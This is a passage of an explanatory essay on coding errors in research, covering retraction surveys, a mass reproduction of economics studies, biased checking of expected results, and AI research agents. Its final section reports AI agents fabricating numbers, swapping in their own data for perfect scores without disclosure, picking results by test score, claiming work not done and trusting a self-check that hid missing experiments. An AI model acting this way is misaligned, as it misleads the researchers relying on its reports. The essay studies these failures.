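Retractions can involve any kind of error, including ones that can't be detected from the published files. In Baldridge and colleagues' review of 884 retraction notices, 28% described problems in preparing or analysing data, and 42% described problems in generating or acquiring data. The second group includes contaminated samples and misidentified cell lines, which nobody could find by reading the code.

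The notices are a poor source for anything more precise. Half are no longer than 109 words. Two reviewers classified each notice separately and disagreed about the reason for 281 of them, almost a third, before the team settled on an answer. Another 294 notices gave reasons outside both categories or were too vague to classify.

For *Opening the black box of article retractions*, Kovacs, Varga and colleagues (2024) surveyed researchers whose papers, about 5,000 in all, are listed in the Retraction Watch database as retracted because of errors in handling data. Fewer than 5% of the recipients began the survey. Among the 217 who gave usable answers about the reason, 120 said that such an error had not caused the retraction. Either the database's labels are often wrong or many authors dispute the official reason.

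The remaining 97 authors most often reported incorrect processing or analysis (16 of 85 usable answers), followed by errors in coding the data (12), errors in entering them (9) and loss of data or materials (9). When asked for the cause, 13 of 93 blamed inattention, 12 a technical problem and 11 miscommunication. The exact shares mean little with so few respondents, but no single check would have prevented most of the mistakes, because no one kind dominated.

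Nearly half of the 97 authors described the stress of the retraction as extreme. When Kovacs and colleagues asked them what they had changed in their work, one lesson that came up was never to admit errors in public. This is a problem for any estimate that relies on authors reporting their own mistakes.

### Rerunning the code of 110 studies

A much better estimate of coding errors comes from economics and political science. The Institute for Replication, led by the economist Abel Brodeur, recruited researchers to rerun and examine the code of 110 recent studies. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024) reported coding errors in about 25% of them. The latest version, *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and gives the same figure.

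The studies, 79 in economics and 31 in political science, came out in 2022 and 2023 in 12 leading journals that require authors to share data and code. The institute's editors recruited some of the reproducers. Others took part in "replication games", one-day events for which small teams pick a study from a shortlist about three weeks in advance. The teams reran and read the code, and tried other reasonable analyses. They spent 13 working days on average, though this varied greatly. The institute then sent the reports to the original authors, who could point out false alarms. About 95% replied, and some disagreement remained over 23% of the articles.

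The teams counted as coding errors any mistakes in defining the outcome, the main explanatory variable or the control variables, and in the sample, the model or the calculation of uncertainty. They also counted differences between the code and the paper, but not missing software packages or wrong file paths. The serious cases included large numbers of duplicated observations, and treatment labels that were wrong for many or all observations, as in the drug trial.

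The code reproduced the published results 85% of the time. If 15% of the studies failed to reproduce and about 25% had coding errors, then at least about 10% had coding errors even though their results reproduced.

Rewriting the analysis was more revealing. In 23 cases, reproducers recoded it in different statistical software and found major differences in three studies and minor ones in ten. Some of these differences may come from the software's different default settings rather than from mistakes. Even so, the result supports writing a second version, as clinical statisticians had long been doing.

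The *Nature* article notes that not all of the errors changed a conclusion, but its main text gives no count of those that did. It also reports that when the teams made other analytic choices, 72% of the originally significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction, and in three studies none did. These figures describe how much the findings depend on judgement, so they cannot be used to estimate the effect of the bugs.

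The 25% is probably too low even for these studies. Only about 30% of the papers came with both the raw data and the cleaning code, so in most cases the teams could not check for a faulty merge or recoding during cleaning. Teams with more coding experience also found the results less robust, which suggests that less experienced teams missed problems. The sample is not random, although only 3.6% of teams chose a paper because they doubted its main results. Journals with looser rules on sharing may well publish more errors, but their papers are harder to check.

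### Preventing errors before publication

The clearest measured benefit of statcheck comes from journals that run it on manuscripts during peer review. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compares two psychology journals that adopted it with two similar journals that did not, using more than 7,000 articles from before and after the change. Inconsistencies fell considerably faster at the journals with statcheck, including those that change whether a result is significant. The journals chose to adopt it, so other reforms at the same time may explain part of the fall.

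Most of the 12 journals in the mass reproduction have a data editor, who reruns authors' code before publication. Across these journals, the percentage of papers that shared data and code rose from 59% in 2014 to almost 90% in 2021–2023. At journals that appointed a data editor in those years, much of the improvement came within the first year. Sharing data and code makes later checking possible, but a quarter of the studies still had coding errors. A data editor who confirms only that the code produces the printed tables would miss an error like the swapped arms in the drug trial.

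Requiring authors to share data does not seem to make them more careful. *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* describes how Wicherts and colleagues once requested the data behind 141 psychology articles and did not receive them for 73%. In a subset of those articles, reporting errors were less common where the authors had shared their data. Later comparisons of journals with and without data-sharing rules found no such relation, so the earlier one may have arisen because careful researchers are more willing to share.

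In code review, a colleague reads the analysis script before the paper goes to a journal. A reviewer who compared the script with the codebook could catch the swapped line in the drug trial. *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science* surveyed psychologists about checking their co-authors' analyses and found that they rarely did anything like this. In that study, 63% of the articles had at least one inconsistent p-value, and articles whose authors had worked together on the analysis did no better. This is only weak evidence against code review, because the study counted inconsistent p-values, not faults in the code. In the survey by Kovacs and colleagues, 76% of the authors had changed how they work since the retraction, some by asking colleagues to check their data and code. The survey did not measure whether they then made fewer errors.

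Reading somebody else's code is slow, and few researchers get credit for it. ERROR, a programme that began at the University of Bern in 2024, pays them to do it. With the authors' consent, a reviewer examines an influential published paper for a fee, plus a bonus that depends on how serious the errors are. The bonus gives the reviewer a reason to check expected results as carefully as surprising ones. It also tempts the reviewer to exaggerate, so somebody else has to judge each report. Counting the errors that reviewers find would still not show how many they miss, which only a test with planted defects could measure.

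## Uneven checking of expected and unexpected results, and the 2025 experiment that measured it

Often only the author checks a piece of research code, so nobody else makes up for the author's uneven checking. *Error detection bias in research* (2010), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong by a researcher writing as neq1, describes how researchers go back through their code when a number is unexpected but usually not when it is expected. Feynman described the same habit in measurement.

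In the post's example, researchers expect a relative risk (one group's risk divided by another's) of about 1.5, and anything from 0.9 to 2.0 would not surprise them much. Suppose the true value is 1.5. If a bug changes it to 3.0, they will probably search thoroughly for an error, but they won't if a bug changes it to 1.2. The worst case is a bug that changes a true value of 3.0 to 1.5, because the expected result then hides a discovery. The swapped line in the invented drug trial is this kind of bug.

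These bugs can also make an improvement look smaller than it is. A commenter on the post, who works on language software, gives the example of an idea that should greatly improve a program. The researcher will hunt for a bug that makes the program worse than before, but if the bug only shrinks the improvement, the researcher may conclude that the idea was weak and move on.

A Stanford research group reported that a coding error in its own work had inflated a value in the direction the group expected. The group said it may have engaged in unintentional "bug-hacking", its term for being more likely to find bugs when their effects contradict one's hypothesis. Its members had also been in a hurry to share the work, so it is unclear whether they missed the error because of haste or because the result matched their expectations.

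### Judging a study by its conclusion

Psychologists had already found that people judge the quality of a study partly by its conclusion. Robert MacCoun, who later argued for blind analysis outside physics, reviewed this research in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (1998). He describes an experiment published in 1979, for which Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. One study compared different states, and the other compared murder rates before and after states adopted the penalty. The experimenters switched which method produced which finding for half the students. Students gave higher ratings to the study that agreed with their view, whichever method it used.

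In 1993 Koehler gave people weak or strong beliefs about fictitious issues and found the same preference, stronger in those with strong beliefs. He also tested experts on both sides of the debate about extrasensory perception, and the sceptics showed a larger effect than the parapsychologists. MacCoun notes that the effect is hard to reproduce in people with moderate views.

Ratings are opinions, but two experiments also measured how often journal reviewers noticed actual mistakes. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, did so by accident. He sent versions of an invented study to 75 reviewers for a journal that promoted behaviourist psychology. The study asked whether rewarding children for an activity spoils their interest in it, which behaviourists denied. Every version had the same methods section, which contained a mistake Mahoney had overlooked. The section described eight children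 divided into groups of three, which is impossible, and a table showed data for 12.

The mistake was pointed out by 3 of 12 reviewers (25%) when the results supported the behaviourist view and by 10 of 14 (71.4%) when the results contradicted it. The difference is large, but the groups were small. Two other groups read versions in which the results were ambiguous and only the discussion section took a side. In those groups the pattern reversed, and 54% of reviewers noticed the mistake when the discussion supported their view, compared with 29% when it did not.

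In a larger experiment, described in Science News' *Journal bias*, the surgeon Seth Leopold and his team planted five subtle mistakes in each of two versions of a manuscript, which they sent to more than 200 reviewers. One version reported that a treatment made a difference and the other that it did not. Reviewers missed most of the mistakes in both versions, but they found about twice as many in the version reporting no difference. They found an average of 0.85 mistakes in that version, or about 17% of those planted, and 0.41, or about 8%, in the positive one.

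### How uneven checking tilts the errors that remain

A short calculation shows how different detection rates affect the bugs that survive. Let q be the share of bugs that produce an expected-looking result. Researchers catch these bugs with probability dₑ, and they catch bugs that produce an odd-looking result with probability dᵤ. Of all the bugs, a share q(1 − dₑ) is expected-looking and survives, and a share (1 − q)(1 − dᵤ) is odd-looking and survives. Expected-looking bugs therefore make up this share of the survivors:

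q(1 − dₑ) / [q(1 − dₑ) + (1 − q)(1 − dᵤ)]

Suppose there are 100 bugs, half of each kind, and researchers catch 20% of the expected-looking ones and 80% of the odd-looking ones.

| | Expected-looking | Odd-looking |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs at the start | 50 | 50 |
| Caught | 10 | 40 |
| Left | 40 | 10 |

Of the 50 remaining bugs, 40 (80%) produce expected results. If only 10% of the bugs had produced expected results at the start, that share would have risen to 31%.

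The size of the tilt depends on how often researchers miss each kind of bug. The number of expected-looking survivors for every odd-looking one is

[q/(1 − q)] × [(1 − dₑ)/(1 − dᵤ)].

The second factor is the ratio of the two miss rates, which is 0.8/0.2 = 4 in the example. The ratio of the detection rates is also 4 here, but the two ratios can differ greatly.

### The World Bank experiment

To measure dₑ and dᵤ for code, an experimenter needs the same bug to give some people an expected result and others an unexpected one. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, built such a bug into a data exercise for applicants to research jobs and fellowships at the World Bank in 2024 and 2025. They had data from 1,036 applicants but limited their main analysis to the 807 who had shown in an earlier question that they could run a regression, because the others' answers were hard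 to interpret. Of these 807, 788 had complete enough data for the main estimates.

The applicants first saw the results of six real trials of programmes that adapt lessons to pupils' levels. All six programmes had raised test scores, by between 0.08 and 0.16 standard deviations. The applicants then guessed the effect of a similar, fictitious programme, and more than 87% of the guesses fell in that range. Ferman and Finamor could therefore be fairly sure which results the applicants would expect.

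The applicants then received the fictitious programme's data, in which 99 marked a missing test score. The data dictionary explained the code. The instructions said that scores ran from −6 to 6, so checking the column's maximum would have exposed the problem. Anyone who left the 99s in would get a badly wrong answer, even if few scores were missing. For example, if schools with the programme have 1.5 more missing scores per 1,000 pupils than schools without it, the 99s alone raise the estimated effect by about 99 × 0.0015 = 0.15 standard deviations.

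Question 3 asked for the programme's effect in one state, and question 4 asked for its effect in another. A random draw decided which wrong result came first:

| | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected result first, 99s left in | +0.149 | −0.160 |
| Unexpected result first, 99s left in | −0.160 | +0.149 |
| Either order, 99s removed | about 0 | about 0 |

Applicants could review and change their answers before submitting, and the recruiters scored only the final version. Someone who discovered the 99s at question 4 could go back and correct question 3, so the question order did not disadvantage anyone. For the experiment, Ferman and Finamor used the answers applicants gave before this final review.

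Of the applicants who got the expected result first, 7.8% noticed the 99s at question 3, compared with 8.8% of those who got the unexpected result first. The difference of 1.03 percentage points has a standard error of 1.99 points and a p-value of 0.61, so chance could easily explain it.

Ferman and Finamor also compared the two groups at question 4. Some people may notice the 99s only when a result looks wrong, so they would find the error at question 3 if the unexpected result came first and at question 4 if it came second. More people in the expected-first group should therefore discover the error at question 4, and the difference between the groups is another estimate of the same effect.

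About 2.0% of the expected-first group discovered the error at question 4, compared with 0.5% of the unexpected-first group, a difference of 1.46 percentage points (p = 0.06). Ferman and Finamor combined the two comparisons, giving more weight to the more precise one, and got a difference of 1.41 points (p = 0.051). Relative to the 7.8% baseline, this is an 18% increase, which their abstract describes as "almost 20% more likely".

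### How strong the evidence is

The combined estimate was not part of the original plan. Ferman and Finamor (2022) registered a pre-analysis plan with the same title and later updated it. Their primary outcome in the plan was the answer to the first question with the 99s. They added the question 4 comparison after running the experiment, as they disclose. That comparison carries about nine-tenths of the weight in the combined estimate.

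The question 4 comparison also depends on very few people. If the 788 applicants were split about evenly, roughly eight people in one group and two in the other found the error at that point, so a handful of different answers could have removed or doubled the effect.

The comparison also assumes that a conflict between someone's two answers is equally likely to alert them to the error whether the positive or the negative answer comes first. If the conflict alerts more people when the positive answer comes first, the estimate is too high. Ferman and Finamor reply that this would itself show that error detection depends on the result. That is fair, but this effect would differ from the one in the plan.

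The p-value has also moved across the usual 0.05 threshold. Ferman and Finamor's first draft, from August 2025, had a sample of 1,065 applicants, of whom 805 qualified. The baseline was 7.6% and the combined estimate was 1.38 points (p = 0.0498). In the draft a month later, which used a slightly different sample, the p-value was 0.0514. Both drafts provide practically the same weak evidence. In the later draft, the estimate was 1.72 points for the 2024 applicants (p = 0.03) and 0.93 points for the 2025 applicants (p = 0.47). The plan specified a one-sided test, which roughly halves these p-values, but the planned comparison is still far from significant.

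The planned comparison doesn't show that the effect is absent either. Its standard error was 2 points, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more. A pilot with 247 applicants to other jobs had given Ferman and Finamor some reason to hope for an effect that large. In the pilot, detection was 8.0% with the expected result and 14.7% with the unexpected one, though the p-value was 0.107.

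The experiment gives much firmer evidence that people missed the error. More than nine in ten qualified applicants overlooked it at question 3, whichever result they got, although they were competing for research jobs and the dictionary explained the 99 code. In the full sample, 9.6% of those who scored above the median on the earlier questions noticed the 99s when the result looked normal, compared with 3.9% of the rest. The more skilled applicants showed no sign of being less influenced by the result.

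### Why "20% more likely" means little bias here

With the measured rates, dₑ is 7.8% and dᵤ is about 9.2%. If half of all bugs look expected at the start, their share among the survivors is

0.922 / (0.922 + 0.908) = 50.4%.

Uneven checking therefore moved the share by less than half a percentage point. The upper end of the combined estimate's 95% confidence interval is an increase of about 2.8 points, which would bring the share to only 50.8%.

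The tilt is small because a 20% increase in a small detection rate hardly changes the miss rate. If researchers caught 80% of expected-looking bugs, a 20% increase would take them to 96% of the odd-looking ones. The miss rates would then be 20% and 4%, and five-sixths of the surviving bugs would look expected. This table applies the formula to each pair of rates, always starting from an even split:

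| Who checked | Caught, expected or welcome result | Caught, other result | Ratio of detection rates | Share of survivors behind expected or welcome results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank applicants | 7.8% | 9.2% | 1.2 | 50.4% |
| Pilot applicants | 8.0% | 14.7% | 1.8 | 51.9% |
| Reviewers, planted mistakes | 8.2% | 17.0% | 2.1 | 52.5% |
| Reviewers, accidental mistake | 25.0% | 71.4% | 2.9 | 72% |
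| Invented example above | 20.0% | 80.0% | 4.0 | 80% |
| Invented, high detection | 80.0% | 96.0% | 1.2 | 83% |

The first and last rows have the same ratio of detection rates, but the bias is negligible in one and severe in the other. Careful but uneven checking leaves fewer bugs than careless checking, but a much larger share of them produce results that look expected. Careless checking still isn't better, because per 100 bugs, the World Bank rates leave 46 that look expected, and the high-detection rates leave 10.

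The effect on an average result is just as small. Suppose slips each move an estimate by 0.15 standard deviations, half of them upwards and half downwards, and people catch them at the World Bank rates. The average over many analyses is then about 0.001 standard deviations too high, while an individual analysis with an uncaught slip is wrong by 0.15. In this setting, the main problem is that people rarely look at their data, and uneven checking adds little.

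Real research could be more biased than the exercise. A researcher works on a result for months and has many chances to get suspicious. If there were 20 such chances, each independent and with the same detection rates as the exercise, researchers would catch 80% of the expected-looking bugs and 86% of the odd-looking ones, and 58% of the bugs they missed would be expected-looking. Independence is unrealistic, since someone who hasn't read the dictionary by the fifth look may never read it. But an odd result can keep a researcher searching for days, which can't happen in a short test for a job. Ferman and Finamor lacked reliable timings, so they measured how often people found the error, not how hard they looked.

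### The case for checking surprising results harder

It can be rational to check surprising results harder, because they are more likely to come from bugs. MacCoun gives the general argument in Bayesian terms. Two people with different priors (the probabilities they assign to a claim before seeing new evidence) can reasonably reach different conclusions from the same evidence, as long as both judge its strength soundly.

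Consider 1,000 analyses, of which 200 contain a bug. Half of the bugs produce a surprising result, while correct code does so only 5% of the time. That gives 140 surprising results, 100 from bugs and 40 from correct code, so 71% of the surprising results come from bugs. Of the 860 expected results, 100 (12%) come from bugs. A researcher will find about six times as many bugs per hour by checking the surprising results as by checking the expected ones.

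Suppose there is time to check 140 analyses thoroughly, and a thorough check finds 80% of bugs:

| | Check the 140 surprising results | Check 140 results at random |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs found | 80 | 22 |
| Bugs left behind surprising results | 20 | 89 |
| Bugs left behind expected results | 100 | 89 |
| Share of remaining bugs behind expected results | 83% | 50% |

Checking the surprising results leaves 120 bugs instead of 178, which helps anyone relying on a single analysis. But it can make an average of many analyses a worse test of whether the expectation is right, because most of the remaining errors favour the expectation and so cancel each other less.

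Researchers can also count the same expectation twice, first when they use it to decide which results to check thoroughly, and again when they treat the results that agree with it as new support. A Bayesian should give an unchecked result less weight than a checked one, but researchers seldom say in published papers how hard they looked for mistakes or why they stopped.

The argument also depends on the expectation being roughly right. If everyone expects a harmful drug to help, correct analyses look surprising and get thorough checks, while a script that swaps the treatment and control arms gives the expected result and gets no such checks.

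MacCoun argues that priors can justify different conclusions, and can justify demanding more proof for one side when one kind of mistake is worse than another. But they cannot justify rating the same evidence as stronger or weaker depending on its conclusion. In a 1992 experiment by Ditto and Lopez, students who tested positive for a fictitious, potentially dangerous enzyme condition were more than twice as likely to repeat the test as students who tested negative. Retesting may have been sensible, but the students who tested positive also rated the condition as less serious and more common, which MacCoun takes as a sign of defensiveness.

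A sensible compromise is to run the same basic checks on every analysis and reserve extra effort for surprising results. If a quick routine check, such as looking at the range of every column, had first removed half of the 200 bugs, 50 would remain behind expected results instead of 100. Expected results would still account for 83% of the bugs left after all checks, because the routine check removes half of each kind, but there would be far fewer wrong results.

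### Expected results and welcome results

Researchers often expect the result they want, but they can also expect a result without wanting it. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, makes a similar distinction between people who defend a belief they care about and people who favour a hypothesis in which they have no stake, and he considers both well documented. The World Bank applicants belong to the second group, since they gained nothing if the fictitious programme worked. Mahoney's reviewers had a professional interest in the answer, which may be one reason the difference was much larger among them.

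An unexpected result can be very welcome, as Chang's protein structure was. *Skewed inspection and malleable hypotheses*, a post from the International Association for the Study of Pain, points out that researchers may find a result more interesting when it challenges accepted ideas, and accept it without much scrutiny. It also describes a 2004 study that recorded conversations in a molecular biology laboratory. When findings contradicted the biologists' ideas, they looked for an explanation about nine times out of ten, and usually blamed the method. A laboratory could have both habits, depending on whether a surprise is inconvenient or exciting.

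A commenter on the LessWrong post argues that because scientists get credit for overturning a consensus, somebody will eventually check a surprising result thoroughly and stand by it. This incentive may help true surprises survive, but it does nothing about bugs behind results that nobody doubts. It also gives researchers a reason not to look too closely at a surprising result that would make their reputation.

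In a placebo test, a researcher looks for an effect where there should be none, such as an effect of a school programme on test scores from the year before it began. A result of zero is both expected and welcome, because it suggests that the comparison between schools is fair. Ferman and Finamor warn that a bug can also produce this result. For example, if the code joins the earlier scores to the wrong pupils, it will obscure any real difference between the schools. The placebo test will then probably pass, and the researcher will have no reason to reopen the code. Ferman and Finamor's experiment did not test this, because neither of its wrong results was zero.

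Blind analysis hides the result, so analysts can't check it more or less carefully depending on whether it is expected or welcome. When the result is already visible, it may help to ask how they would have treated the opposite result. MacCoun describes a 1985 follow-up to the death-penalty experiment in which Lord and colleagues told some students to try to be unbiased, which had no effect. When they told others to consider how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite, the bias disappeared. An analyst can list the checks that a result with the opposite sign would have prompted, and then run them.

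## Errors in research carried out by AI agents, from 2024 on

The applicants in the World Bank experiment could have opened the data file and seen the 99s, but when an AI agent carries out a whole study, nobody else may ever open the file. In 2024 Chris Lu and colleagues introduced the AI Scientist, one of the earliest systems to automate every stage of a machine-learning study. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) describes how the system generated an idea, adapted a code template, ran the experiments, drew the figures, drafted a manuscript and simulated a peer review. A second version in 2025 no longer needed the templates. By then, several papers generated by AI with varying amounts of human help had passed peer review at machine-learning and language-technology conferences or their workshops.

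*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Beel and colleagues evaluated the AI Scientist in 2025 and found manuscripts with invented numerical results and experiments that did not support the conclusions. In the same year, Chen and colleagues introduced MLR-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research tasks, and reported fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases they inspected. That figure counts both numbers that no program produced and numbers from badly run experiments, and the two need different checks. It also describes the coding agents of 2025, and later models differ widely from them and from each other.

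### Failures that the finished paper hides

Luo and colleagues tested for four specific failures, one at a time, in two open-source systems: Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2, which used OpenAI's o3-mini to write code. They invented a task so that no model could have seen the answers in training. The data are strings of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red", determines whether a string is labelled "accept" or "reject". The system has to find a method that learns the rule from examples.

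To test for data leakage, in which a method trains on the cases meant for testing it and so scores too well, Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that has learned the rule perfectly then scores about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score means something is wrong. In 20 runs, the AI Scientist v2 reported 100% three times and 97.5% once. It got these scores by replacing the supplied data with a small sample or with data it had generated itself, not by training on the test cases. Some of the resulting papers did not mention the replacement. The prompt had given 80% or 70% as the best known result, so a perfect score should have led to a check.

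Both systems also chose results by their test scores. A careful researcher compares methods on separate validation data and uses the test data once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst, and reversed only their test scores. After the reversal, the AI Scientist v2 picked the top-ranked candidate in 31.5% of trials, down from 82%, and the lowest-ranked in 49%, up from 0. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but less.

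Testing several methods and reporting only the best score inflates results even when every line of code is correct. Suppose five methods are each right 70% of the time, and each is tested on its own 1,000 cases. Chance alone moves a score by about 1.4 percentage points, so the best of the five will score about 71.7% on average. A paper that reports only that score shows an improvement that does not exist.

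The evidence was weaker for the remaining two failures. When asked to pick four of 20 datasets, Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 drew 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when given the best known scores and 18% without them. When two equally valid measures of accuracy disagreed, neither system consistently reported the more favorable one, though Agent Laboratory's choice depended heavily on which measure the prompt listed first.

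Luo and colleagues then tested how well a checker could find these failures. For each kind of failure, they assembled 200 projects, half of them faulty, and gave an AI classifier built on Gemini 2.5 Flash either the paper alone or the paper with its code and trace.

| Failure | Paper only: caught / false alarms | Paper, code and trace: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of datasets | 67% / 52% | 87% / 42% |
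| Data leakage | 47% / 56% | 83% / 22% |
| Misleading choice of measure | 42% / 44% | 76% / 29% |
| Selection by test score | 32% / 25% | 67% / 27% |
| All four | 47% / 44% | 78% / 30% |

Given only the paper, the classifier did about as well as chance. Adding the code and trace helped a great deal, but a false-alarm rate of 30% is still high. If 100 of 1,000 projects had one of these faults, the classifier would catch 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 sound projects, so only 22% of its flags would be correct. Luo and colleagues planted many of the leakage and measurement faults by hand, and planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. The test did not include human reviewers.

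### 135 papers from nine agents

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on recent models. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed follow-up studies to 15 computational papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. They also set conditions each study had to meet. Nine agents then each attempted all 15 studies, with the original code and data, internet access and no time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it for up to five rounds, until it judged its work complete.

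None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed a separate integrity check, which compared each paper with the agent's code and records. The counts below are out of 15 papers per model, and one paper can have several faults.

| Model | Passed integrity check | Paper and code disagreed | Numbers contradicted the records | Claimed work not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
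| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 12 | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The total of 114 combines models with very different results. Six never passed, while GPT-6 Astra passed almost three-quarters of the time. Claude Opus 5 satisfied 59.5% of the individual integrity items, and its successor, Opus 5.5, 90.4%. Newer models had come out by December 2026, so even the best rates in the table may be out of date.

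The standard was also strict, because one failed item failed the paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reanalysed the published verdicts and counted 2,376 items, or about 18 per paper. GPT-6 Astra satisfied 97.8% of its items. If failures were independent, a paper with 18 items would pass all of them with probability 0.978¹⁸, or 67%, close to the 73% observed. Many of the faults were small discrepancies between the work and its description. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. Items that checked for results typed directly into the code failed only 1% of the time. In a hand-checked sample, most of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different run or quantity.

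GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the top scorer, so it may have favoured its own work. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it also ranked the OpenAI models first, so favouritism is unlikely to explain their lead. But Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of those papers while GPT-6 Astra had passed six, and the two judges disagreed on eight. The share of papers that fail therefore depends a good deal on the judge. Lee and colleagues compared their grading with the scientists' own opinions, and the two agreed in all 41 cases on whether a paper achieved its goal. However, they did not ask the scientists to check the papers against the logs, so this agreement is little evidence that the integrity verdicts are correct.

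### Wrong computation

A faulty formula, unit or filter can produce a wrong result without stopping the program. In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) studied such errors in CMBAgent, an agent system for astrophysics. Their 14 tasks used CAMB, a program that predicts patterns in the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. They ran each task ten times with each of three systems, all built on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model.

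The model alone failed to produce a usable file in about 91% of runs. CMBAgent without CAMB's documentation usually produced one, but in about 47% of its runs it computed the wrong curve from the right inputs. With the documentation, its average score rose from 0.15 to 0.85 out of 1. Moving from the model alone to CMBAgent without documentation, a moderate improvement, had therefore replaced many crashes with silent errors, and only adding the documentation removed most of those errors.

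Two tasks still failed almost every time. In one of them, most runs left out the setting `raw_cl=True`, which stops CAMB from multiplying each value of its spectrum by ℓ(ℓ + 1)/2π, where ℓ is a whole number that increases as the angular scale gets smaller. CAMB does this multiplication by default, a convention that makes plots easier to read. At ℓ = 800 the factor is about 102,000, and Rawat and Flek report an error of roughly 10⁵. CAMB gives no warning because both versions are legitimate outputs, but someone who knew the expected size of the numbers would notice the error at once.

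Larger models make subtler mistakes. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the data from a published study of 7,802 patients with an eye disease. They used the original study's code and results as the reference for checking Claude's work. They tested three kinds of request in each of three versions of the Claude app and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 27 runs. In nine runs, Claude only proposed research questions. In another nine, it wrote and carried out its own statistical plan, and in the last nine it followed a plan that the researchers supplied.

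All nine of Claude's plans named the right statistical methods. In the 17 analyses that finished, the simple survival curves, which show how many patients have yet to reach an outcome as time passes, were nearly identical. The errors appeared in the more complicated steps of choosing variables for the regression formula, selecting patients for the group, and computing a measure of the model's accuracy. A mistake in selecting patients can be as small as requiring a patient to read "more than 70 letters" on an eye chart when the definition says "at least 70".

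A good plan did not predict correct code, so a supervisor who approves the plan and then trusts the result would miss these errors. Rerunning the analysis would not help much either, because the same errors recurred in independent sessions within one version of the app. The written summaries were closer to the output and matched the logs in nearly all runs, though one run's crash and restart were left out of the report. A clinician who compared the longer narrative summaries with the original paper found eight of the 17 fully satisfactory, and two runs contained clinically important errors.

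Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between understanding a method and carrying it out in *PRBench*. They gave agents 30 physics papers and asked them to rebuild the code from the text and reproduce the numbers. Physicists at Peking University had already reproduced each result. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78% for understanding the method and 92% for delivering everything required, but 43% for correct code and 21% for accurate data. Accurate data counted for 60% of the total, so the agent's overall score was 34%. No agent scored above 90% on every measure for any paper. These results show why a complete set of files is weak evidence of a correct result. They date from March 2026, before the models that did best in *Into the Unknown*, and may understate what current agents can do.

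### Missed anomalies

Some results are odd enough that a specialist would investigate them. Rawat and Flek also gave CMBAgent four research problems, using a mode with more planning and review. One was to estimate the mass of the dark matter around the galaxy NGC 3198. Across five runs, the answers differed by a factor of about 800, and none was close to the published value. Three runs also gave implausible values for how concentrated the dark matter is. CMBAgent flagged none of these problems. Unlike in the eye-disease study, comparing repeated runs would have exposed the error.

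A result can also look normal when the data cannot determine it. In another task, CMBAgent fitted supernova data to estimate the Hubble constant, which describes how fast the universe is expanding. The data cannot determine that constant without a separate measurement of the supernovae's true brightness. The runs allowed values from 50 to 90, and the estimate reflected only that range. The middle of the range is 70, close to the values astronomers obtain by other methods, so an uninformative result looked like a successful measurement. The prompt in Rawat and Flek's appendix asks for the constant, so their description of fitting it as a departure from the task is unfair, but a careful analyst would still have explained that the data could not determine it.

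Lee and colleagues document a case in which every step from the code to the false statement is visible. Claude Fable 5 was comparing kernels, mathematical functions that its method depended on:

1. The plan called for testing four families of kernels at two settings, n_k = 6 and n_k = 7.
2. The script that launched the experiments listed those families only at n_k = 7. A shorter list is still a valid list, so the script ran normally.
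3. All 41 experiments on the list finished.
4. The agent wrote a second script to check that nothing was missing. It took the list of expected experiments from the launch script instead of the plan.
5. The check reported "41/41" experiments complete and no missing outputs.
6. In later reviews the agent relied on that report, and the four planned experiments at n_k = 6 never ran.

The mistake was in the list, so a check based on the same list could not find it. A comparison with the original plan would have shown that four experiments were missing.

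Lee and colleagues read 64 traces by hand and found overly lenient checking of this general kind in 58. They drew the sample from 105 of the 135 papers. Seven agents would produce 105 papers, but they write that the sample covered all nine agents, so it is unclear how well the newest models are represented.

### Flaws noticed and left in place

Agents often do find the problem. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from published research in seven fields and ran eight agents on each, for 800 runs in total. The agents used Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 from Anthropic, GPT-5 mini from OpenAI, Gemini 3.5 Flash from Google, and four models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.7-Max). Each agent had to review its own report at the end. An AI judge then checked the report, code, data and logs for 45 kinds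 of failure.

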